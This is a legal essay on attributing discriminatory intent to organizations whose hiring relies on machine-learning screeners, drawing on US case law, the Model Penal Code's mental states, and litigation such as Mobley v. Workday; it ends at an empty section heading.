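# Attributing Intent to Organizations That Deploy Machine Learning Systems

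## What counts as intent, and how a learned model comes to decide

Attributing intent to an organization means treating it as having meant a result, or as having known that the result would follow. Much of the law punishes harm only if someone had such a state of mind, or punishes it more severely if they did. Because an organization has no mind, courts have usually looked at the states of mind of its people, such as the executive who gave an order or the manager who read a complaint. Machine learning makes this harder. Employers, lenders and landlords now use statistical models, which software builds from records of past cases, to decide or help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a lease. When such a model treats one group worse than another, often no employee chose that outcome, and the employees who knew something about it may each have known only a part.

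Fraud depends on the speaker's state of mind. As Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, someone who passes on a falsehood while honestly believing it has not committed fraud. American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on one group without adequate justification, and a plaintiff can prove it without showing intent. Most of the writing about models and discrimination concerns hiring. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, report more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources and consider hiring the best documented instance of a problem that also occurs in healthcare, finance and criminal justice.

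### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law has the clearest vocabulary for intent. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes. The Code offered legislatures four defined terms to replace words like "maliciously", which "have no fixed meaning" (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states with provisions that the Code influenced. The wording varies a little, and Pennsylvania's statute, for example, uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely".

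Suppose a roofer tips rubble into the street and injures someone below. If he aimed at a man he hates, he acted purposely, because the injury was his "conscious object". If he only wanted to clear the roof but could see that the rubble was bound to hit someone in the packed street, he acted knowingly, because he was aware that injury was "practically certain". If the street was quiet, but he knew people sometimes walked along it and tipped the load without looking, he acted recklessly. He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. If it never crossed his mind that anyone used the street, though a reasonable roofer would have checked, he was negligent, because he should have been aware of the same sort of risk and was not.

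Strict liability, the level below negligence, does not depend on state of mind. A town might fine anyone whose debris lands on the road, however careful he was. The Code mostly limits strict liability to minor violations, but it is common in civil law. A manufacturer is liable for physical injuries caused by a defective product, even though, as Cooper and colleagues remark, it almost never intended them.

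The Code ranks its mental states, so proof of purpose also satisfies a statute that requires only knowledge or recklessness. When an offence requires knowledge of an existing fact, awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it does not. A dealer who strongly suspects that his stock is stolen and deliberately avoids asking therefore counts as knowing that it is. The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, but its definitions of mental states refer to awareness and conscious objects, which a corporation has only if somebody or something supplies them.

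### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Discrimination law draws its own line between purpose and knowledge, and the leading statement of it is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans an absolute preference for civil service jobs, ranking any veteran who passed the examination above every ordinary nonveteran applicant, regardless of score. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee for twelve years, had the second-highest score on an examination for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners but ranked behind five male veterans. On another examination she had the third-highest score but ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower than she did.

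She argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by discriminating against women. Nobody thought the legislature had set out to harm women, but she argued that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of what they do, and that this harm was as certain as "if tails is up, heads must be down", in the words of a lower-court judge.

The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the legislature must have known that most veterans are men. But Justice Stewart wrote that discriminatory purpose means more than awareness of consequences. The decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least in part "because of" its adverse effects on the group, not merely "in spite of" them. Massachusetts had wanted to reward veterans and had accepted the effect on women.

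Foreseeability still counts as evidence under this test. The Court allowed in a footnote that effects this inevitable support "a strong inference" that the legislature desired them. The inference failed in this case because preferring veterans was a legitimate aim and the legislative history pointed away from a wish to exclude women. Justice Marshall, dissenting, gave such evidence much more weight. He wrote that wanting to help one group does not rule out wanting to hold back another. He argued that courts must look at how uneven and foreseeable an effect is, and at what other means were available, because reliable evidence of motive is scarce. Most states only gave veterans extra points, while Massachusetts had picked one of the harshest formulas in the country. He would have made the state prove that sex played no part in the choice.

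On the ladder, *Feeney* requires purpose and treats knowledge as evidence of it. The ruling concerns government, and Feeney brought no claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. But the distinction between purpose and knowledge fits a screening model uncomfortably well. An organization that keeps a model because it is cheap and accurate, knowing that it passes fewer women, is in roughly the same position as the Massachusetts legislature.

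### Building a screening model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) separates two programs that people tend to treat as one. The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a score. The trainer, which people write or at least set up, produces the screener from records of past cases.

Someone must first decide what the score will predict. An employer wants good workers, but whoever trains the model needs a number for each past case. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of police hiring, where some officers make many arrests and others build trust with residents. If arrests are the target, the department will hire people who resemble the officers who make the most arrests. Often the real quality is hard to measure, so developers use a proxy, such as managers' ratings. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended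 Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose model rates women as less suitable candidates. He adds many more records of women, but nothing changes because the problem is in the human ratings he used to measure suitability. When a vendor sells the tool, its data scientists usually choose the target, perhaps with a client's advice.

The same people assemble the data. They decide which past workers or applicants to include and which facts about each one to give the trainer, such as degrees, years of experience, and gaps between jobs. They may withhold sex or race for legal reasons. Zhao and Wei (2026) explain in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that records from job platforms don't show why a person never applied for a post. She may have been unsuited to it or uninterested, or she may never have seen the advertisement.

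The objective function is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Cooper and colleagues warn lawyers not to confuse it with a goal. The objective is a mathematical formula that the developers wrote down, while the goal is what they hoped the model would do, which nobody can write directly in mathematics. This makes intent harder to establish, because the developers may have no record of their goal beyond the formula.

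Training itself is easiest to see in a very small model. Let

score = *a* + *b* × (years of experience) + *c* × (employment gap),

where the last item is 1 for an applicant with a gap and 0 for one without. The trainer searches for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the average of (past rating − score)² as small as possible. Suppose past employees with a gap received ratings 0.3 points below those of colleagues with equal experience. The error is then smallest when *c* is −0.3, and every future applicant with a gap loses 0.3 points. No one typed that number. No one need have had any opinion about employment gaps. If more women than men have gaps, women lose more points on average, even though sex appears nowhere in the formula. Kleinberg and colleagues stress this last point: a model that is formally blind to sex may still rely on something that goes with it. Commercial models can have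 millions of weights or more, and then no single one can be read off as "the gap penalty".

The developers check the result on records they held back from training. Someone must then set a threshold, the score above which an applicant passes. Lowering it can change how many women pass relative to men, even if the model stays the same. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe the usual split of control, in which the vendor designs the algorithm and the employer chooses the vendor and the configuration, including filtering thresholds, mostly without being able to inspect the algorithm. The employer's applicants may be quite different from the people in the training records. Monitoring is also divided, because the employer sees who passes and the vendor controls updates and retraining. Vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not log their settings, so it can be hard to work out later why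 a particular applicant was rejected.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people are still responsible, because once they have chosen the target, the data and the candidate inputs, the screener follows mechanically from those choices and cannot do "literally anything". That seems right, and it makes a harmful result easier to trace to the choice that produced it. But the argument is about causes, and someone can choose a target that causes a gap in pass rates without any idea that the gap will appear.

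The link between choice and result is weaker still when an employer uses a general-purpose language model to grade résumés, because another company trained the model and did not design it for any particular job. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Models from 2024 onward favoured women or showed no gap, and the racial gap changed direction in the same way. An employer that upgraded its software could therefore have reversed which sex its screener favoured without anyone there making a decision about sex.

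### Rules that someone did write

Intent is easier to identify when a person wrote the rule than when a model learned it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the trade news site HR Dive, the agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant was rejected immediately, applied again about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and was offered an interview. The company denied the allegations and settled for $365,000 (EEOC, 2023). If the allegations were true, someone at the company chose those ages and put them into the software, so a court would have had little trouble determining the rule's purpose.

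Amazon's experimental résumé scorer shows the other pattern. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team began building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, and that the company's own specialists found that it disfavoured women. In 2015, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon edited the tool to treat women-related terms as neutral. By early 2017 the company had dropped it because it could not be sure that the tool wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate. A hand-written rule can be removed by deleting the offending line, but after Amazon neutralised the terms it knew about, training could still teach the model to discriminate through others.

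Still, a hand-written rule can have effects its author did not intend. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that half of US companies have a filter to exclude applicants with more than six months out of work. Probably few of the people who wrote those filters were thinking about women. Yet *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, cites research that found wage penalties of up to 31% for returning mothers with interrupted work histories, so the filters probably exclude many such mothers. A written rule does, however, have an author who knew the criterion and can be questioned about it. Many real systems combine written rules with learned models. Zhao and Wei note that production systems still use hard filters alongside learned rankings.

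### The résumé screener

In a hypothetical case, an employer licenses a résumé screener from a vendor. The screener passes 300 of the 1,000 men who apply and 200 of the 1,000 women.

Three people each know one fact about this, and no one knows all three. The vendor's data scientist knows that a feature called "employment gap" lowers women's scores. The employer's HR analyst knows the pass rates. The vendor's product manager knows of an almost equally accurate variant of the model that would pass 290 of the men and 250 of the women, which is ten fewer men and fifty more women than the current model passes. The manager shelved that variant.

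The arrangement is realistic. Sharma and Molamohammadi find that each party in such a chain sees only the segment it controls, and that no one sees the whole chain.

The model itself is unlikely to have the missing intent. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) discusses philosophers who think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's attitudes, such as contempt or animosity, and he assumes that present systems have no such attitudes. He adds that, on this view, one could still condemn the people who built a system if they deliberately embedded a bias or negligently overlooked one.

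None of the three employees meets *Feeney*'s test on these facts. The data scientist knows about a cause but not how many women it turns away. The analyst has the numbers but no explanation for them, and could suppose that the men were better qualified. The product manager comes closest, having chosen between two models, but would meet the test only if he or she shelved the variant at least partly because it passed more women. Shelving it to avoid delay or keep a little accuracy would be acting "in spite of" the effect on women, which does not meet the test.

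Suppose one person knew everything these three people know. She would know that the screener passes fewer women, part of the reason why, and that a nearly equal substitute was available. If she kept using the screener, a court would have a serious case that she acted knowingly, and perhaps some initial grounds for inferring purpose. In fact, two of the three people work for the vendor and the third works for the employer, whose applicants lost out, so it is unclear whose intent, if anyone's, the screener's continued use reflects.

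## Proving intentional discrimination when a model screened the applicants

Suppose one of the 800 women whom the résumé screener rejected sues the employer for disparate treatment. She has a two-year gap in her work history and an otherwise good record. She could sue for disparate impact without proving intent, but Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. To win a disparate treatment claim, she must prove that the employer rejected her because she is a woman. Employers seldom admit to that, and American courts have spent half a century working out how a plaintiff can prove intent without an admission. They developed these methods with human decision-makers in mind, such as a personnel manager or a supervisor with a grudge.

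### Rules that name the trait

Direct evidence of discrimination requires no inference. Examples are an email telling recruiters to stop hiring women and a written policy that sorts people by sex. A plaintiff who has such a policy does not have to show that anyone felt hostile. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension plan that made women contribute about 15% more than comparable men because women on average live longer. Although the average was accurate, the Court held the plan unlawful because many individual women do not outlive the average man.

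If an employer gives its model each applicant's sex and lets the model lower women's scores, the accuracy of the predictions would make little difference to the employer's legal position. Scherer, King and Mrkonich point out in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that the main clause of Title VII does not mention intent. It forbids treating people worse "because of" a protected trait, and an employer that uses such a model does that even if nobody at the company has a view about women.

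The clearest software example of direct evidence of intentional discrimination is still the iTutorGroup case. The EEOC alleged that the company's software used age cutoffs that turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. If proved, the cutoffs would have been direct evidence on their own, whether the person who chose them disliked older people or merely thought that pupils preferred young tutors. The case settled, so no court ruled on the point.

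The résumé screener doesn't take sex as an input, but it does take employment gaps, which correlate with sex. The Supreme Court considered a similar correlation in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), where a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension vested. Vesting depended on years of service, which tend to increase with age. The Court held that firing someone over years of service is not in itself age discrimination, because an employer can take account of service while ignoring age. It left open the case of an employer that targets workers close to vesting on the assumption that they are old. So using a proxy amounts to disparate treatment when someone adopts it as a stand-in for the trait, as a developer would by adding the employment-gap feature to keep mothers out. The plaintiff would have to look for proof of that purpose in the developer's messages, though,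 since the feature's weight of −0.3 would be the same whatever the reason for adding it.

Proving intent requires less inference with some model inputs than with others. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, and that Meta then used the scores to decide whom to lay off. The judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

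### When the stated reason is a score

Most plaintiffs have no direct evidence of intent and rely on *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. He joined a protest in which drivers stalled their cars to block the roads to its plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the protest.

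The Supreme Court used Green's case to set out three steps. First, the plaintiff makes a *prima facie* case, meaning enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. He shows that he belongs to a protected group and applied for an open job he was qualified for, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. Second, the employer must state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. Third, the plaintiff gets the chance to show that this reason is a pretext, a cover for the real one. Green might have done so with evidence that the company had rehired white workers who took part in comparable acts. Discrimination becomes a likely explanation once the plaintiff has ruled out the ordinary reasons for a rejection and shown that the employer's stated reason is false.

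The woman with the employment gap can satisfy the first step because she was qualified, the job was open, and the screener passed men with similar records. The employer will answer that she scored below the threshold.

It is not obvious that that counts as a reason. Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), an employer must produce an explanation but need not persuade the court that it is the true one. The explanation must be clear and specific enough to give the plaintiff a fair chance to rebut it. With the three-term model described earlier, the employer could meet that standard by explaining that the gap lowered her score by 0.3 points and that she would otherwise have passed. This is much harder with deep learning. As Scherer and colleagues explain, a neural network combines the inputs through many layers, so the final parameters no longer correspond to "education"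 or "experience", and even the developer may be unable to reconstruct how the network reached a score. The employer could describe what the model predicts and what data went into it, but could not explain why this woman received her score.

A court could refuse to accept a bare score as the employer's reason, on the ground that it leaves the plaintiff nothing to rebut. The presumption from the *prima facie* case would then stand and she would win. That would push employers towards models they can explain, but it would also make them liable for intentional discrimination because their software is opaque, and opacity is poor evidence of motive. Courts are more likely to accept the score. They already accept subjective reasons, such as a poor impression at interview, when the employer gives a factual basis for them, and a score with an account of what it measures is arguably less subjective.

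If a recruiter rejected an applicant because of her model score, the usual pretext argument fails, because pretext means a false reason and the employer gave the true one. Proving that the score was wrong would just show that the employer trusted a bad tool, and many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason. She would do better to look at how people used the score and set the threshold. Recruiters may have advanced men who scored below the threshold, or someone may have moved the threshold after seeing who passed. Such evidence concerns human choices, and it is the kind the Supreme Court suggested in McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green.

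### Whether juries will infer intent anyway

Employers may still have more to fear from juries than this suggests. In *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, Creel and Rynarzewska rely on *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Under that decision, a jury that disbelieves the employer's stated reason may combine its disbelief with the *prima facie* case and infer intentional discrimination, with no further evidence of motive. Creel and Rynarzewska expect employers to argue that they relied on the tool in good faith and had no reason to suspect it, which jurors may find hard to believe. They report that in Pew Research Center surveys, more than eight in ten American adults worry about bias in AI hiring decisions, and over half are very or extremely concerned. Well over 90% of people aged 65 and over, who often sit on juries, are worried. High-income professionals,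 whom defence lawyers usually want on a jury, share the concern.

The argument is persuasive about the risk of going to trial, but the people surveyed doubt the software, whereas *Reeves* concerns a juror who thinks the employer is lying. Someone can be sure that a tool is biased and still believe the HR manager who says she trusted it. A juror who thinks the manager should have suspected the bias has found negligence, which is far less culpable than purpose. Judges can also keep a case from the jury, and *Reeves* acknowledged that some plaintiffs will discredit the employer's reason and still have too little evidence of discrimination. The surveys measured attitudes, not verdicts, and the AI hiring suits that Creel and Rynarzewska list had settled or were still pending. For now, the effect is probably on what employers will pay to settle.

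In the constitutional case *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the federal government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for cancelling grants because of their viewpoint. Judge Colleen McMahon compared this argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase "the devil made me do it". An employer who blames its screening model can expect a similar response. If that argument fails, the decision is attributed to the employer, but a plaintiff claiming disparate treatment must still prove why the employer made it.

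### What 5.2 standard deviations prove

Plaintiffs can also try to prove intent from statistics, by showing that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure". Lawyers call this a pattern-or-practice case, and most federal appeals courts that have ruled on it allow this method only for the government and for class actions. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a trucking company employed 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The government added testimony about more than forty individual incidents. The Supreme Court found this evidence sufficient and said a court can sometimes infer a discriminatory motive from the mere fact of differences in treatment. Once plaintiffs prove such a pattern, the court presumes that the employer rejected each member of the group for a discriminatory reason, and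 the employer has to show otherwise.

Four weeks later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the strength of the statistical evidence depended on which labour market was used for comparison. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405 over two years. With the city included, where many Black teachers worked, about 62 would have been expected by chance, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which labour market was right, and repeated a rule of thumb that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on chance as the explanation.

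For the résumé screener the comparison group is easier to settle, because it consists of the people who applied. Of 2,000 applicants 500 passed, a rate of 25%. If sex had no connection with passing, the standard deviation of the difference between the men's rate and the women's would be

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.0194.

The actual difference is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and 0.10 ÷ 0.0194 is about 5.2. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in four million tries.

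The calculation shows that sex and passing are connected among these applicants, but not why. In *Teamsters*, only eight of 1,828 drivers were Black. Once the Court had ruled out chance, few explanations remained, and most of them involved somebody deciding to keep Black applicants out. The screener's results have a readily available innocent explanation, which is the penalty for employment gaps that the trainer drew from managers' past ratings. A figure of 5.2 is just as likely if that penalty explains the results as it is if somebody wanted fewer women.

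The figure also grows with the number of applicants. The same pass rates among 100 men and 100 women would give only 1.6 standard deviations, while a one-point gap (30% against 29%) among 100,000 of each would give 4.9. A vendor's model may well screen that many applicants, so it could fail the two-or-three rule over a difference that few people would call discrimination. Scherer and colleagues think significance tests have little practical value for samples this large, and would have courts ask instead whether a correlation is reasonably large.

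### Changing only the name

Researchers can give a model the same résumé repeatedly under different names, which they could not do with a trucking company's hiring office. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b) score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned the candidates' sex and race at random, so qualifications did not differ systematically between the groups. Among candidates with similar experience, education and skills, the models gave higher scores to women than to men, and lower scores to Black men. With a fixed cutoff score, these differences would change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of a job by roughly one to three percentage points.

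This is better evidence of cause than the 5.2 standard deviations, because random assignment rules out employment gaps and every other difference in the candidates' records as explanations. The models responded to the signs of race and sex. If the woman's lawyers ran the same test on the deployed screener and her score rose under a man's name, the employer could still truthfully say that it rejected her because of her score, but it would be harder to call the score a nondiscriminatory reason.

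The experiment involved no employer, however. The researchers wrote the instructions, and the companies that trained the models had no particular vacancy in mind. An employer that buys such a model may never have heard of the result. The direction of the bias is also weak evidence of motive, because a software upgrade can reverse it. Inferring intent becomes reasonable when the employer has seen results like these for the models on offer and picks one because of whom it favours. The choice is then the evidence of motive, and the measured bias shows what the employer was choosing.

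### Whether a model can be the biased subordinate

An employer can be liable for intentional discrimination even when the person who made the final decision was unbiased. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One issued him a disciplinary warning, and the other reported that he had violated its terms. A vice-president of human resources, who did not share their resentment, read his file and fired him. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable when a supervisor acts out of that kind of hostility, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or similar harm, and thereby proximately causes it. This is known as the "cat's paw" rule. Staub sued under a statute that protects service members, but courts also apply the rule to Title VII claims.

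The screening model seems to fit the supervisor's role, since it supplies a tainted score and a recruiter with no ill will acts on it, perhaps without opening the résumé. Causation might be easier to prove than it was for Staub. But the rule also requires a hostile motive and an intention to cause the harm, and present models very probably have neither. A court that let the model stand in for the supervisor would be dropping the rule's intent requirement.

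The managers whose ratings trained the model are better candidates for having discriminatory intent, since they are people and may have been prejudiced. If they marked down returning mothers out of contempt, their contempt helped to produce the −0.3. But Staub's supervisors were trying to get Staub fired, while a manager who underrated a colleague in 2021 was not trying to harm a stranger who would apply in 2026. *Staub* does not obviously extend to that manager's ratings.

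Plaintiffs could more easily link a model's discrimination to human intent if the model kept learning from the employer's current recruiters. Plaintiffs suing the software vendor Workday allege that one of its tools detects when a client disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If that happened, recruiters who rejected older applicants would also be reducing other older applicants' chances at the same employer's later jobs. The plaintiffs could then point to the recruiters' motive as a cause of the tool's recommendations. Workday told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence of this.

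### *Mobley v. Workday*

That allegation comes from the leading American case on AI hiring. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and years of experience in finance, IT support and customer service. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and he alleges that every one rejected him. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

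Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He filed a more detailed complaint, and in July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of it proceed (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024).

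The part of the case that survived depends on whether Workday was its customers' agent. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Lin held that Workday could be one, because Mobley plausibly alleged that its customers had given it a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She reasoned that it made no difference that software did the work, because otherwise an employer could escape the law by giving a discriminatory task to a program instead of a person. But the maker of a spreadsheet program would not become an agent if an employer used the program to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, since the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers.

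Mobley also alleged that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The judge accepted that the tools could plausibly detect his race from his Morehouse degree and his age from his 1995 graduation. She also accepted that his 100 rejections, some at odd hours, and his allegations of biased training data plausibly showed a disparate impact. But she dismissed the intent claims because Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, and under Ninth Circuit precedent an employer's being "merely aware" of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough to show intent. *Feeney* set the same standard for governments.

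She allowed Mobley to seek to restore the claims if discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, turned up evidence of intent. Plaintiffs usually can't get that evidence once their claims are dismissed, because the vendor holds it and a dismissed claim gives no right to discovery. Mobley could still use discovery because his disparate impact claims went forward.

In May 2025 the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that its customers used its features in different ways and that the applicants' qualifications differed. Judge Lin replied that the applicants shared a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. That phrase concerned only whether the claims were similar enough to proceed together,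 not whether there was intent to discriminate, and the standard of proof at that stage was close to plausibility. Workday speculated that the group might number in the "hundreds of millions", but she did not consider that a reason to withhold notice.

A shared model changes what a group of plaintiffs can prove. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of local managers had made pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion, with no common policy connecting them. A single model that scores every applicant is almost by definition a common policy. If evidence of intent emerged against a vendor like Workday, it could apply to a very large number of rejections.

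The litigation has since widened but has not returned to the question of intent. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the age claim, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. In March the judge held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports two further rulings. In May a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias tests as privileged but ordered it to produce demographic reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the reports are relevant to what it knew about disparities. In June Judge Lin allowed claims under California law, holding that Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct whether or not its customers are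 liable.

On July 6 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings restored the intentional discrimination claims. The workforce reports may help show knowledge, but under the 2024 order Mobley would need to show more than knowledge.

### *Harper v. Sirius XM*

In a second case, Arshon Harper, who is Black, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan in August 2025. He alleges that he applied for about 150 positions and that the company rejected him for all but one, according to the National Law Review. According to Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026), he claims that the company's screening tool, from the vendor iCIMS, uses past hiring data to score applicants on their schools, home zip codes and employment histories, which can act as proxies for race. Harper pleads both disparate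 impact under Title VII and intentional discrimination, partly under Section 1981, an 1866 statute that prohibits race discrimination only when it is intentional.

He filed without a lawyer but now has several, including Roderick Cooks, who also represents Mobley. In January 2026 Sirius XM asked the judge to rule for it on the pleadings. The two sides finished their written arguments on March 12, according to the docket service PacerMonitor, and in mid-August Metz Lewis still described the case as in its early stages, with no findings of fact.

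To oppose the motion, Harper's lawyers submitted iCIMS's guides to its analytics and AI features, including one on complying with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The guides may help him argue that Sirius XM could have measured how its screening treated Black applicants. If the Michigan court follows Judge Lin's reasoning, that argument will not save the intent claim, because it would show at most that the company knew how its screening treated them.

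## Disparate impact: liability without proof of intent

Harper's other claim, for disparate impact, does not depend on what anyone at Sirius XM knew or wanted. Such claims go back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* At a plant in North Carolina, Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. These rules kept out Black workers far more often than white ones, largely because the state had given Black children worse schooling. Nothing showed that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance.

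Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, notes in a 2026 report that Duke Power adopted the diploma rule the year after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, and added the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Despite this timing, the lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, left that finding in place but still ruled against the company. He reasoned that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them. An employer's good intentions therefore do not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job.

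### Three steps for the résumé screener

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court ruled against workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery who relied on statistics showing only that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. It required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and to persuade the court that the employer's business reason was inadequate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII. It kept the requirement to identify a specific practice but made employers prove their business reason.

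A plaintiff must therefore start with a particular practice that causes a disparity. One model with one threshold handled all 2,000 applications, so the woman with the employment gap can easily name the practice. A common way to measure the disparity is the selection ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The two models compare as follows:

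screener in use: 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

shelved variant: 0.25 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.86

The screener would have had to pass 240 women, forty more than it did, to reach 0.8. But the guideline is only a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Bains puts the usual cutoff at a probability below 5%. The screener's gap is 5.2 standard deviations, far beyond that cutoff. The variant's four-point gap is about 2.0 standard deviations, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. An employer that switched to the variant would therefore satisfy the guideline but could still be sued.

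Next, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The screener predicts the ratings that managers gave past employees. Evidence that it predicts them well helps the employer but isn't conclusive. If the managers marked down people with employment gaps for reasons unrelated to their work, the model could predict the ratings accurately and still fail to measure job performance. Good evidence may also be hard to find, because the vendor's records may come from other companies and the employer has no performance data on the people it rejected.

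If the employer proves business necessity, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer "refuses to adopt" an alternative that would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity. The shelved variant is an obvious candidate, but the vendor's product manager shelved it, and the employer has never heard of it. If the woman's lawyers found the variant and proposed it, and the employer kept the old model, that would be a refusal. It is less clear that an employer can refuse something it doesn't know exists. So although the doctrine doesn't require proof of intent, its last step may still depend on what the employer knew.

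### Many models, nearly as good

Variants like this one are common in machine learning. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues discuss "model multiplicity", meaning that many models can predict the same thing about equally well. The facts in a résumé overlap, so a model without the employment-gap feature can recover some of the same information from years of experience. Training on a slightly different sample of the same records also changes the weights while barely changing the average error. The resulting models may disagree about applicants near the threshold, and so pass different numbers of women. Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model will often be available, and that companies should have a duty to look for one.

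Whether a variant is equally good can be hard to settle. Suppose the vendor tests both models on 2,000 records, and they disagree about 5% of them. Chance alone would then typically shift the difference in their accuracy by about

√(0.05 ÷ 2000) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. If the current model scores 80.0% and the variant 79.6%, the test can't show which is really better. An employer could call the variant inferior on this evidence, and a plaintiff could call the two equal. The result of a lawsuit may then depend on who bears the burden of proof, and at this step the plaintiff does.

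### Barriers or hidden motives

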